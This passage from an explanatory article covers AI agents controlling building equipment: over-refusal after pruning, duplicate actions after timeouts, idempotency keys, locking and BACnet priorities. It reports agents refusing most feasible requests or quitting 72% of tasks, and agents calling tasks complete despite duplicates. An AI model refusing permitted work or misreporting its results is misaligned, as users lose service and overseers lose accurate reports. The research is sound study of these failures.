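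Telling agents that they could quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. Telling them that they must quit in cases such as when they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. That loss is small partly because several open models almost never quit and their helpfulness rose slightly. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety on average but lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, with GPT-4o's helpfulness falling by 0.31.

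Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, but the model quit 72% of the tasks. Its helpfulness score barely changed, perhaps because it started at only about 1 out of 3. Every scenario was deliberately underspecified, so the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a clear request.

### Small models that refuse too much

Home systems often run small models on local hardware, and developers may shrink these further by pruning (removing parts of the network). In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's Alexa group pruned four Qwen models, retrained them on smart-home commands, and tested them on HomeBench and two other datasets.

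Light pruning did little harm, but heavy pruning made one model refuse most requests that it could have carried out. Before pruning, Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of HomeBench requests that were at least partly possible. With half of the model removed, it refused 56.2% or 80.8% of them, depending on the pruning method. The version that refused 80.8% also took no action on 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only those.

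Pruning also tended to reduce accuracy more on the details of a command than on its general form. At 50% pruning, accuracy fell by 20.7 percentage points on the value to set and by 14.5 on which property to change. A heating agent with this weakness might correctly choose to change the setpoint but set the wrong temperature.

One larger model was much less affected. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. Removing 70% of the experts made no significant difference to its accuracy. The results may not hold outside the Qwen family.

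### What simulated homes leave out

For each request in HomeBench and SimuHome, software chose a goal, such as lowering the humidity in the living room, and a language model wrote a sentence to express it, so there was always a right answer. A real person who says "it's stuffy" may want a window open, want the meeting to end, or just be making conversation. SimuHome counts a complaint as resolved if, for example, the temperature moves in the right direction, but that doesn't show whether anyone became comfortable, and neither benchmark measures whether the neighbours objected.

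Simulated users also don't get tired of questions. A real tenant might ignore them, answer carelessly, or go back to the wall thermostat. An agent that asks often could therefore score well in simulation and still fail in an office.

HomeBench's mix of requests is also artificial. About 40% of its test instructions are entirely invalid, and the share in a real building is probably much lower. If it were 2%, a model that refuses 7.7% of valid commands, as the unpruned Qwen3-4B did, would wrongly refuse about 75 of every 1,000 requests. Even if it correctly refused all 20 invalid ones, nearly four out of five of its refusals would be mistakes.

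## Why do agents repeat actions, and how can a repeat be made harmless?

An agent usually repeats an action because it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. Suppose the building manager asks the office agent to send tenants a notice about a water shut-off. The agent calls the messaging service, but the call times out after 30 seconds. If the agent sends the notice again, the tenants may receive it twice, but if it doesn't, they may not find out about the shut-off until the water goes off.

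Better models only partly solve this problem. Designing commands so that a second copy does nothing is more reliable. Some commands are already idempotent, meaning that they have the same effect whether the equipment carries them out once or several times. For others, the agent can attach an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a command it has already carried out.

### What a timeout can mean

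The timeout on the water notice could mean any of three things:

- The request never reached the messaging service, so the agent needs to send it again.
- The service sent the notice, but its reply got lost on the way back. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. A look in the sent folder would show that the job is done.
- The request is still in flight, perhaps waiting in a queue, and the service will send the notice after the agent has stopped waiting. This is a late commit. For now the sent folder is empty, just as it would be if the request had never arrived.

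A repeat can also happen without a timeout. Some networks resend a message until they receive confirmation that it arrived, so the service may receive one request twice and act on both copies. The agent gets an ordinary success reply and has no reason to check anything.

### How often agents send twice

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how agents cope with each of these faults. Li built LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents do routine office work, such as billing several customers or emailing three of them individually, and every instruction ends with a request to perform each action exactly once.

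LIMBO can inject twelve kinds of fault. Four are plain errors, such as an outage. The other eight either leave the outcome unclear or cause a hidden repeat, and the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the action happened. Grading relies on a ledger of every actual effect instead of the agent's account. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, some of them inside three commercial agent programs.

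These are the shares of episodes with a duplicate, for six frontier models (including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) and two weaker ones:

| What went wrong | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, but the action had happened | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error, but the action had happened | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, with the request still in flight | 56% | about 70% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

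(Li left the ninth model, the old GPT-4.1, out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.)

When a request succeeds but the acknowledgement is lost, frontier models rarely repeat the action, because they check whether it went through before resending. This check misleads them when the request is still pending. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout on a LinkedIn post, listed the recent posts, didn't find it, and posted again. The original went through 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, when the agent had already reported the task as completed.

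Waiting before resending didn't help, because agents didn't wait long enough. In LIMBO, a sent email can take two minutes to appear in the sent folder, so an email that goes out 90 seconds after the request may not be visible until 210 seconds after it. If an agent gets a timeout at 30 seconds and waits two minutes, it will check the folder at 150 seconds, find no email and send again. In all 123 late-commit episodes where the agent waited at least a minute and then resent the email, it created a duplicate.

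When writes took effect late, agents did better if they asked for help. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate, 25%, and in one episode it avoided a second LinkedIn post by asking the on-call operator. Across the frontier models, writes that agents could not check led to fewer duplicates (13%) than writes they could check (28–31%), because agents usually asked the operator when they could not check. But LIMBO's operator can see what really happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes, whereas a real building manager would probably check the same sent folder as the agent and also find it empty.

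These rates apply only after a fault has occurred, and LIMBO doesn't measure how common the faults are. If the office agent sent 50 messages a day and one in a thousand ended in a late commit, a 56% duplicate rate would mean about ten duplicates a year. That might be tolerable for water notices but not for rent charges.

The agent might not tell the manager about the duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

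The request to do everything exactly once also made agents look more careful than they might be in practice, since few managers would think to add it. When Li removed that request for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check can resolve and from 58% to 71% on late commits. Agents also didn't clearly take more care with actions they couldn't undo. They repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

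### Why checking alone can't guarantee one notice

Li proves that no amount of checking fully solves the late commit. In the proof, Li compares two situations that look the same to the agent. In one, the request was lost, and the notice will go out only if the agent resends the request. In the other, the request is stuck in a queue, and the notice will go out an hour after the timeout.

1. Suppose the agent follows a rule that always gets the notice out within ten minutes of the timeout. The rule can include any checks.
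2. If the request has disappeared, only a resend can get the notice out. So the rule must make the agent resend within ten minutes.
3. If the request is stuck, every check in those ten minutes gives the same answer as if it had disappeared, because nothing has happened yet.
4. The agent therefore has the same information in both situations, follows the rule in the same way, and resends.
5. An hour after the timeout, the stuck request goes through as well, and the tenants have two notices.

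The same argument works for any deadline, since the delay could always be longer. It also works if the agent acts partly at random, because it would resend with the same probability in both situations. Nothing in the proof is specific to language models, so a person with the same sent folder would face the same problem.

There are three ways to avoid this problem, each of which drops one of the proof's assumptions. First, the agent can stop trying to finish the job every time and instead ask a person or report the notice as uncertain, though this risks a missed action. Second, the service can guarantee a limit on the delay. If a request always takes effect within a time Δ or not at all, and the sent folder lags by at most λ, the agent can wait Δ + λ after the timeout, check the folder, and safely resend if it finds nothing. Li notes that few services publish such a limit. Third, a second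 copy can be made harmless.

### Why reusing one key can

Suppose the messaging service acts at most once on each key and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent attaches the key "water-notice-4127" to its request and keeps resending with that key until it gets a reply. Then:

1. Every copy carries the same key, including the original stuck in a queue, any copy that the network makes, and every resend.
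2. The service acts on at most one of them.
3. The agent keeps sending until the service replies, so the service acts on at least one.
4. The notice therefore goes out exactly once.

The agent never has to find out which situation it is in. For a notice to two hundred tenants, Li's version of the proof also requires an interrupted batch to resume where it stopped. Giving each recipient a separate key would have the same effect.

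This proof assumes that the service eventually comes back. If it doesn't, the agent will resend forever and the tenants will hear nothing. The proof also assumes that the service stores the key for longer than any copy can be delayed. If the service deletes keys after a day, it will process a copy delayed by two days as a new request.

In LIMBO's normal setup, only billing and one of the social platforms accept keys. To test their effect, Li let every non-idempotent write accept one, mentioned this in the tool descriptions, and changed nothing else. Agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For the four models in this comparison, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% after late commits and from 74% to 7% under double delivery.

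The remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys badly. In 432 cases an agent resent a late request with its original key, and none led to a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to a duplicate. Software between the model and the service can prevent these errors by choosing the key itself and overriding any key the model supplies. In an office, the gateway could do this.

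### Waiting compared with keys

Li also tested how far waiting can replace keys. Software intercepted each resend and held it until a set time after the original request, plus an allowance for any lag in the records. It then let the resend through only if a check still found no record that the original had taken effect. The original request always took effect after 90 seconds in one version of the experiment, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other.

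| Method | Exactly one effect, 90-second delay | Average time | Exactly one effect, long delays | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides, no keys | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | – | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys available, agent decides | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |
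| Keys attached by software | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

(The times are simulated.)

With a short, known delay, waiting worked better than keys as the agents used them, and a two-minute wait reached 99%. With long delays, an hour's wait reached only 84%, because in 18% of cases the original request was still in flight when the hour ended. Li chose the spread of delays, so the exact percentages would differ for a real service. But if the delay has no upper limit, any fixed wait will sometimes be too short.

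Waiting to resend can also make a notice arrive too late. If the manager asks for the notice at quarter past one and the water goes off at two, an agent that waits an hour to resend avoids a possible duplicate, but if the first attempt failed, the notice goes out after the water is already off. With a key, the agent can resend immediately without risking a duplicate.

### Retries that make things worse

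Many software libraries resend failed requests automatically, without informing the program that made them. When Li put such a layer underneath the agents, the share of episodes with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The model could not check before a retry, because the library resent the request before the model saw a result. A team that connects an agent to a messaging service should find out what its library does by default, and turn off automatic retries for any request without a key.

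A safer layer checks first. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a wrapper that works like this:

1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or failure, it reports that to the agent.
3. If the reply is unclear, it pauses and runs a check written for that task, which can return yes, no or unknown.
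4. After a yes, it reports success. After a no, it resends with the same key. After an unknown, it tries again until it has used up its allowance of attempts.

The check has to cover everything the task needs. For an invoice, it confirms that the record exists and has the right amount and invoice number, because a half-finished write can leave fields missing. Somebody has to write such a check for every kind of action.

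Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper on two office tasks with a small Google model. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out, the wrapper cut duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. But they instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking and not to use keys, so the gain over an ordinary agent is probably smaller. Li included a check-before-retry wrapper in LIMBO and found almost no benefit for frontier models, which already check. Claude Opus 5.5 got 77% of episodes exactly right with or without it. The weakest of the four models in that test improved from 59% to 62%.

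A more elaborate wrapper made GPT-6 Sol, a strong model, worse at handling late commits. The model was told that the wrapper would verify before any identical retry, and it then asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the wrapper couldn't detect requests in flight either. A gateway that verifies before retries should report that the outcome is unknown, without telling the model that it will resolve the uncertainty.

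### Keys that change when they shouldn't

A key works only if all attempts at the same action share it and no other action uses it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content, and a time bucket, meaning the block of time in which the attempt falls. They don't give the length of the bucket. If it were ten minutes, an attempt at 10:09:50 and a retry at 10:10:20 would fall in different buckets and get different keys, so the service would carry out both.

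The wrapper's own retries avoid this problem because they reuse the key from the first attempt. It arises if the agent calls the tool again and the wrapper computes a new key. With the one retry that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues allow, the algorithm as published resends the request and then reports failure without reading the reply, so the agent may well try again. If two attempts come 30 seconds apart at a random time, there is a 5% chance that they fall on either side of a ten-minute boundary.

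Longer buckets lower that chance but block more legitimate repeats, such as unlocking the door for a second courier, because both unlock commands get the same key.

Making the key from the notice's content is also risky, because a language model may phrase the same notice differently each time. For example, "Water off at 2 pm" and "The water will be off from 14:00" would produce different keys.

tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, recommends deriving the key from the action's position in the workflow, so that rewording has no effect. For the office agent, the gateway could number each request when a person makes it, and build the key from that number, the action and the recipient. A resent notice would then keep its key, while the second courier would get a new one. This still depends on recognising what counts as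 a new request. If the manager types the same instruction again because nothing seems to have happened, the number changes and the key no longer helps.

In conference slides, Munjal recommends that the receiving service also save the key and the effect together, in a single database transaction, so that a crash can't leave one without the other. This works for a refund stored in the database, but the transaction can't include sending a text message or opening a lock. If the service crashes after sending a text but before saving the key, it will send the text again. If it saves the key first and then crashes, it may never send the text. The designer has to decide which failure is worse for each action. For a water notice, sending none is surely worse than sending two.

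Two copies of a request can also arrive within milliseconds of each other, for example when an agent issues several tool calls at once. If the service looks up the key for both copies before recording it for either, it carries out both. The service therefore has to check and record the key in one atomic step before it acts, so that only one copy can proceed.

### Commands that equipment can safely repeat

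LIMBO tested digital services, so applying these lessons to heating and locks is an inference. The two proofs should still hold because they don't depend on what a command does, but the percentages may differ.

Many building commands don't need a key if the designer makes them absolute, so that they specify the final state instead of a change from the current one. If the heating is at 19 °C, "set to 20 °C" leaves it at 20 °C however many times the command arrives. A relative command such as "raise by 2 °C" gives 21 °C the first time and 23 °C the second.

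| Relative command | If it arrives twice | Absolute version |
|---|---|---|
| Raise by 2 °C (from 19 °C) | 23 °C | Set to 21 °C |
| Toggle the lock | The lock ends up as it started | Lock |
| Boost the heating for another hour | Two extra hours | Heat to 21 °C until 15:00 |

Toggle commands are the most dangerous to repeat. If an agent sends a toggle command to lock the front door at night and the command arrives twice, the second copy unlocks the door, and both appear to have succeeded.

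LIMBO gives some indirect support for absolute commands. Some of its database writes set a record to a given value, much like a setpoint command. Frontier models caused no duplicate effects with naturally idempotent writes like these.

People often make relative requests, such as "a bit warmer, please". The agent or gateway should convert such a request to an absolute value once, store that value, and reuse it for any retry. Suppose it reads 19 °C, sends "set to 21 °C", and gets a timeout although the command worked. If it starts again from the tenant's words, it will read 21 °C and send "set to 23 °C", raising the temperature a second time even though both commands were absolute.

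A conditional command can also make a repeat harmless. One of LIMBO's services accepts a change to a ticket only if the ticket's current status matches the one the agent expects. The equivalent for heating is "if the setpoint is 19 °C, change it to 21 °C". A second copy of the command would do nothing because the setpoint would already be 21 °C.

Even absolute commands can cause trouble if they arrive late. If "set to 22 °C" is delayed and somebody sets 19 °C in the meantime, the old command will undo the newer one when it arrives. An idempotency key won't prevent this if the late copy is the first to reach the controller. The conflict is between two different commands, so it needs a rule about order or expiry. Repeating a command that looks idempotent can also have an effect if the device uses a timer. A second "unlock" doesn't move the bolt, but on some locks it might restart the countdown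 to relocking and leave the door unlocked for longer.

### What the standard tool labels cover

Software between an agent and its tools must be able to identify which commands it can repeat. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools, has labels for this. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) reports that the latest specification is dated July 28, 2026, and that the maintainers were still planning the next release in November.

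The definitions in the official Python software kit, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, set cautious defaults. If a tool that can change things has no "idempotent" label, the value is assumed to be false, so a client should not treat a repeat as harmless. If it has no "destructive" label, it is assumed to be destructive. These labels are only hints, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), many servers don't provide labels, and clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

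The labels also don't measure how much harm a building command could do. In MCP, a change is destructive if it does more than add something. On a plain reading of the definitions, three of the office agent's tools would come out like this:

| Tool | Destructive? | Idempotent? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the heating to a given temperature | Arguably yes, since it overwrites the old value | Yes |
| Send a notice to tenants | No, since it only adds a message | No |
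| Unlock the front door | Unclear | Yes, unless it restarts a timer |

A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions might therefore ask before changing the heating but send two hundred texts without asking. An unlock command can also be correctly labelled as safe to repeat even if it was unsafe to send once.

MCP has no standard field for an idempotency key. Each request has an ID, but it can't identify a repeat, because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to reissue the request with a new ID if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The same revision removed the client's ability to reconnect and collect a missed reply. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat a closed reply stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but by then the text may already be on its way to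 the tenants.

A tool's developer can still add a key as an ordinary parameter, as Li did in LIMBO. Li argues that MCP itself should include a standard key for tools that aren't idempotent, a declared way to check the result of every write, and published limits on delays. The standard key seems most valuable for messages, since agents used keys when the tools offered them. For equipment, a reliable way to check the result may matter just as much, because older controllers are unlikely to accept keys.

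### Repeats without any fault

Agents can also repeat actions when every message arrives and every reply is correct. LIMBO reports duplicates in 0.0% of its fault-free episodes, which suggests that such repeats are rare in short tasks. But an episode in its basic setup allows at most 40 tool calls and ends when the task does, whereas an office agent may run for months.

Long-running agents can repeat an action for other reasons. An agent that shortens its record of past events to save space may delete the entry for a notice it sent, then send the notice again. One that checks hourly for unfinished jobs may keep telling tenants about the water because nobody marked the job as done. A heating agent that monitors only the room temperature may keep raising the setpoint while the radiator warms up. The Electric Elves agent that kept postponing one meeting was in a loop of this kind.

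The gateway could stop the repeated water notices by tying a key to the original request, because every copy would carry the same key. This would not work if the model made up a new key for each call. Neither kind of key would stop the heating loop, because each command sets a new temperature and so looks like a new action. The heating loop needs a fixed upper limit on the setpoint, a rule against further changes until the room has had time to respond, or a cap on how often the agent may act.

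## What happens when several commands reach the same equipment?

By default, the equipment follows the last command it receives, even if the sender didn't know about the previous one. A single heating zone can receive commands from two agents serving different tenants, the weekly schedule, the building manager and a technician with a laptop. Idempotency keys don't resolve these conflicts, because they only catch copies of the same command.

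Software for running several AI agents together mostly leaves this problem to its users. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI have no rule about which agent may change shared data, so conflicts are discovered only afterwards, if at all.

### A lost update

Suppose two tenants share a zone set to 20 °C. One asks agent A to raise the temperature by one degree, and the other asks agent B to lower it by two.

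1. Agent A reads 20.
2. Agent B reads 20.
3. Agent A adds 1 and writes 21.
4. Agent B subtracts 2 and writes 18.

Suppose a zone is set to 20 °C, and two agents read that setting before either changes it. One tenant has asked for 1 °C warmer, so the first agent writes 21 °C. Another has asked for 2 °C cooler, so the second agent writes 18 °C. The zone ends at whichever value was written last, and one tenant's change is lost even though both agents report success. Database engineers call this a lost update. If one agent had finished before the other started, the result would have been 19 °C whichever went first. Serialisation prevents lost updates by ordering the commands so that the result is the same as if they had run one after another.

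Absolute commands make repeats harmless, but they contribute to this problem. If the controller itself carried out "add 1" and "subtract 2", the zone would end at 19 °C in either order, but a repeated command would be applied twice. A gateway can avoid both problems by accepting the relative change with an idempotency key, then reading the current value, calculating the new one and writing it in one uninterrupted step.

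Serialisation doesn't make 19 °C the right temperature. The tenants still disagree, and somebody has to decide between them.

### A single queue

The gateway can queue every job for the zone and run them one at a time. Agent A's job reads 20 and writes 21. Agent B's job then reads 21 and writes 19.

Each queued job has to include both reading the setpoint and writing the new one. If the agents read the setpoint themselves and queue only their writes, "set to 21" and "set to 18" run in order, but the second still overwrites the first and leaves the zone at 18 °C.

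The main drawback of queueing commands is delay. Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues (2019) timed a smart door lock over 100 trials in *Transactuations* and found that it took 3.6 seconds on average to respond and 9.8 seconds at worst. With one queue for the whole building, a light-switch command behind five lock commands would typically wait 18 seconds. Separate queues for each device avoid this, but the system then has to coordinate two queues for a job that needs both a door and a light.

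A device that never replies can permanently block its queue, so each command needs a limit on how long it can run. Even then, a command that times out may still take effect after the next one has started. Each command also needs an expiry time, because it can become outdated while it waits. For example, a command to unlock a door for a courier at noon shouldn't run at 12:10, when the courier has left and somebody else may be at the door.

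### A lock that expires

Agents can also take turns by reserving the zone. Programmers call the reservation a lock, or a lease if it expires automatically. "Lease" is clearer here because "lock" could also mean a door lock.

Agent A takes a 30-second lease, reads 20, writes 21 and releases the lease. Agent B has to wait, then takes the lease, reads 21 and writes 19.

As with the queue, the lease must cover everything from the read to the write. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), four simulated agents made conflicting changes to the same orders. Locking each call separately left 4.91 conflicts per run, compared with 4.97 without locks. Holding one lock for the whole task removed the conflicts, but each agent waited an average of 112 milliseconds. The wait would be much longer if an agent held the lock while its model was running.

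The lease expires so that a crashed agent can't block the heating forever. Unfortunately, the gateway can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one:

1. Agent A takes the lease, reads 20, and stalls for 40 seconds.
2. After 30 seconds the lease expires. Agent B takes it, reads 20 and writes 18.
3. Agent A wakes up and writes 21.

Agent B's change is still lost. The gateway can prevent this by numbering the leases and refusing any write that carries an older number than the latest lease. Agent A's write would carry number 41, and the gateway would refuse it because it had already issued lease 42.

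Leases can also cause deadlock. If one agent holds the fan and waits for the damper while another holds the damper and waits for the fan, neither can continue until a lease expires. Agents can avoid this by reserving either all the devices they need at the start or none of them, or by all reserving devices in the same order.

Slow models make these problems worse. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on ten tasks that had them competing for shared resources, such as the settings of a computer cluster. With no coordination, only 13% of trials passed. With conventional locks, trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks each, and the agents finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one at a time.

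VOLTTRON's *Actuator Agent* describes how ordinary control programs on this building control platform request time slots on devices from a component that manages write access. Some low-priority tasks can lose their slot to a more important task, but by default a running task gets 60 seconds to clean up first. That seems wise for physical equipment, because a program that has closed a damper for a test needs time to open it again.

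### A version check

Instead of reserving the zone, an agent can check at the last moment that nothing has changed. The gateway keeps a version number for the setpoint and increases that number after every change.

1. Both agents read 20 °C, version 17.
2. Agent A sends "set to 21 if the version is still 17". The gateway accepts this and moves to version 18.
3. Agent B sends "set to 18 if the version is still 17". The gateway refuses.
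4. Agent B reads 21 °C, version 18, and sends "set to 19 if the version is still 18".

Nothing is locked while a model runs, so a stalled agent doesn't block anyone else. But the comparison and the write have to be a single step. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested agents' database changes while another program altered the same records. When the other program made its change between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check.

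The version number should come from the gateway's own record of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, mostly from models that copied the number badly. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number matched the new version. When software kept the number instead, the same test produced no unsafe writes. The models tested were small, and larger ones may copy more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that.

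Version checks also block many harmless commands. If somebody corrects the zone's name while agent A is thinking, the version changes and the gateway blocks a good setpoint. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the version check blocked 80% of the commands that would have been safe despite a change. Checking the conditions that matter, such as "the setpoint is still 20 and nobody is repairing the heating", blocked none of them. But somebody has to list the right conditions, and this check missed all five hazards that the researchers had deliberately left off the list.

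After a refusal, the agent has to redo its work. This takes little computation if the gateway only has to repeat a subtraction, but much more if a model has to plan again. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, version checks caused 0.95 restarts per trial. The agents were slower than if they had taken turns, and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

CoAgent instead tells an agent what has changed and lets it repair only the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. However, in 5% of trials the model misjudged whether a change mattered. That error rate might be acceptable for controlling a light, but it is far too high for controlling the front door.

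A check that runs when an agent writes also can't protect an agent that only reads. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a case in which an agent read the first version of a support ticket and passed it on just before a second version replaced it. The agent had written nothing, so no check ran. An office agent could make the same mistake by reading that the front door is locked, then telling the manager so moments after somebody unlocks it.

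### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a failure of this kind on October 19 and 20, 2025, though it involved no AI agents. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault was in the automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

One program regularly produced new address plans, and three copies of a second program, called enactors, independently applied them. Before starting to apply a plan, an enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

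1. One enactor passed this check, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, many newer plans appeared, and another enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was long out of date.
4. The other enactor was now clearing out very old plans, and deleted the one that had just come into force.

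The main address now pointed nowhere, and the automation couldn't repair it. Engineers restored the records by hand about two and a half hours later, but the knock-on failures lasted until the following afternoon.

Each enactor already used transactions to keep its individual updates consistent, but it compared the plans' ages too long before it wrote the update. Making the comparison in the same step as the write would probably have stopped the old plan. The clean-up also needed to check whether a plan was in use. A building has the same weakness if an agent checks once that its weekend heating plan is current, then applies it to forty zones one by one while the manager changes the plan.

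Expiring leases caused a separate problem during the recovery. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one, and many had lapsed during the outage. The software had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before finishing, then went back in the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines to break the cycle. A lease time that is long enough on a normal day can be too short when many machines reconnect at once.

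### Who outranks whom in BACnet

Queues, leases and version checks treat all senders alike, but a fire alarm should override a comfort request whichever arrives first. BACnet, a common communication protocol for building equipment, handles this with 16 priority levels, of which level 1 is the highest. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains that each command goes into the slot for its level, and the equipment follows the highest-priority slot that isn't empty. A sender releases control by writing the special value NULL to its slot, and the next filled level then takes over. If all 16 slots are empty, the equipment uses a preset value called Relinquish_Default.

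Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* gives the usual meanings of the priority levels. Level 1 is for manual life safety, 2 is for automatic life safety, 5 is for critical equipment control, 6 is for minimum on and off times, and 8 is for a human operator. The building's designers can assign most of the others.

A slot stays filled until something clears it, so a forgotten command can block lower-priority commands. Suppose a technician switches off a ventilation fan at level 8 to replace a belt, then goes home without releasing the command. The agent writes at level 12 and the schedule at level 16, so neither can turn the fan back on.

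| Event | Level 8 | Level 12 | Level 16 | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning schedule starts | empty | empty | on | on |
| Technician switches the fan off | off | empty | on | off |
| Tenant complains, agent switches it on | off | on | on | off |
| Evening schedule ends | off | on | off | off |
| Manager releases level 8 weeks later, at night | empty | on | off | on |

The controller accepted the agent's command, but the command had no effect when the tenant needed it. Weeks later, the same command started the fan in an empty building. The agent therefore has to read back the value in force and the priority level setting it, as well as its own slot. If a person's command at level 8 is overriding its own, the agent should tell the manager and clear its slot, not try again at a higher priority.

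An agent that makes comfort changes should probably have its own level between 9 and 15, so that it can override an ordinary schedule at level 16 but not a person at level 8. Writing at levels 1 to 5 would let it override the minimum on and off times that protect motors from frequent restarts. Level 16 is a poor choice because any command that doesn't specify a level goes there, so the agent and other software would overwrite each other.

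The gateway should set the priority level and clear the slot when the agent's change is due to end. Otherwise the agent's command stays in place, like an override a technician forgot to remove. The connecting software's default behavior is also worth checking. In Schneider Electric's building management system, an ordinary write goes to level 16, but "forcing" a value puts it at level 8, where it looks like an operator's command.

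BACnet's priority levels don't prevent lost updates between agents that write at the same level. Two agents at level 12, for example, share one slot, so the second write replaces the first, and either agent can clear the other's command. Agents that share a level still need a queue or a version check.

Some setpoints have no priority levels. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that physical outputs always have them, but that manufacturers decide whether to include them for stored values, which often include setpoints. Without priority levels, the most recent write takes effect. The installer can check each setpoint for a list of priority slots.

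### When the door has already opened

Many jobs need several commands, and a failure or a competing job can leave a job half done. Databases solve this with atomic transactions, in which either all the changes happen or none do, and nobody sees a half-finished result. A job that opens a door can't be atomic in this sense, because people can see the open door and walk through it before the rest of the job has finished.

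*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020; presented at EuroSys 2021) adapts these ideas to homes. In one example, a weekly routine opens the garage, sends a robotic rubbish bin out to the driveway and closes the garage. If someone starts a bedtime routine at the same moment, that routine may close the garage door on the bin.

SafeHome offers three ways to serialise routines:

- Only one routine runs at a time in the whole home.
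- Routines that share no devices run together, and the others take turns.
- Routines can overlap even if they share devices, as long as the final state matches what some one-at-a-time order would have produced.

Under the last option, called eventual visibility, people may see odd combinations along the way. This option still protects the bin, because the routine reserves the garage door from its first command to that door until its last.

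A routine reserves all its devices before it starts. If it can't reserve one of them, it releases the rest and tries again, which avoids deadlock. It can lend a device it isn't using to another routine, but the loan ends after 1.1 times the expected duration, and a borrower that hasn't finished by then must abort. Ahsan and colleagues preferred reservations to version checks because undoing commands disrupts the people in the home.

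The SafeHome tests used emulation, with scenarios based partly on records from three real homes. In a busy family morning with 29 routines and 31 devices, eventual visibility was about as fast as running commands without coordination. Its median delay was one-sixteenth of the delay when only one routine could run at a time. In a simulated factory, eventual visibility was 23.1% slower than running commands without coordination. The final state always matched the result of running the routines one at a time in some order, which wasn't true without coordination.

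These delays depend on the devices. SafeHome allows 100 milliseconds for a short command, so it would need much longer estimates for a door lock as slow as the one Sengupta and colleagues timed.

SafeHome routines are atomic, meaning that either every required command takes effect or the system undoes the routine and tells the user. Users can mark less important commands as optional, so a light that doesn't respond won't stop the front door from locking. SafeHome can't undo 15 minutes of watering, so it just turns the sprinkler off. If another routine has since taken over a device, the undo skips that device to avoid causing a lost update.

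When a quarter of the devices failed during simulated runs, eventual visibility aborted more routines than the stricter options because it ran more of them at once. But it undid the smallest share of the aborted routines' commands.

At the 2019 USENIX Annual Technical Conference, Sengupta and colleagues presented a way to keep the software's records accurate, without trying to undo physical actions. In one security app, the software sends a command to sound an alarm and records that the alarm is on. If the command gets lost, the alarm stays silent, and the app never tries again because its record shows the alarm as already sounding. The researchers analysed the code of 182 smart-home apps and found that 99 could have unintended effects of this general kind when something failed.

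Their replacement, called a transactuation, works in stages:

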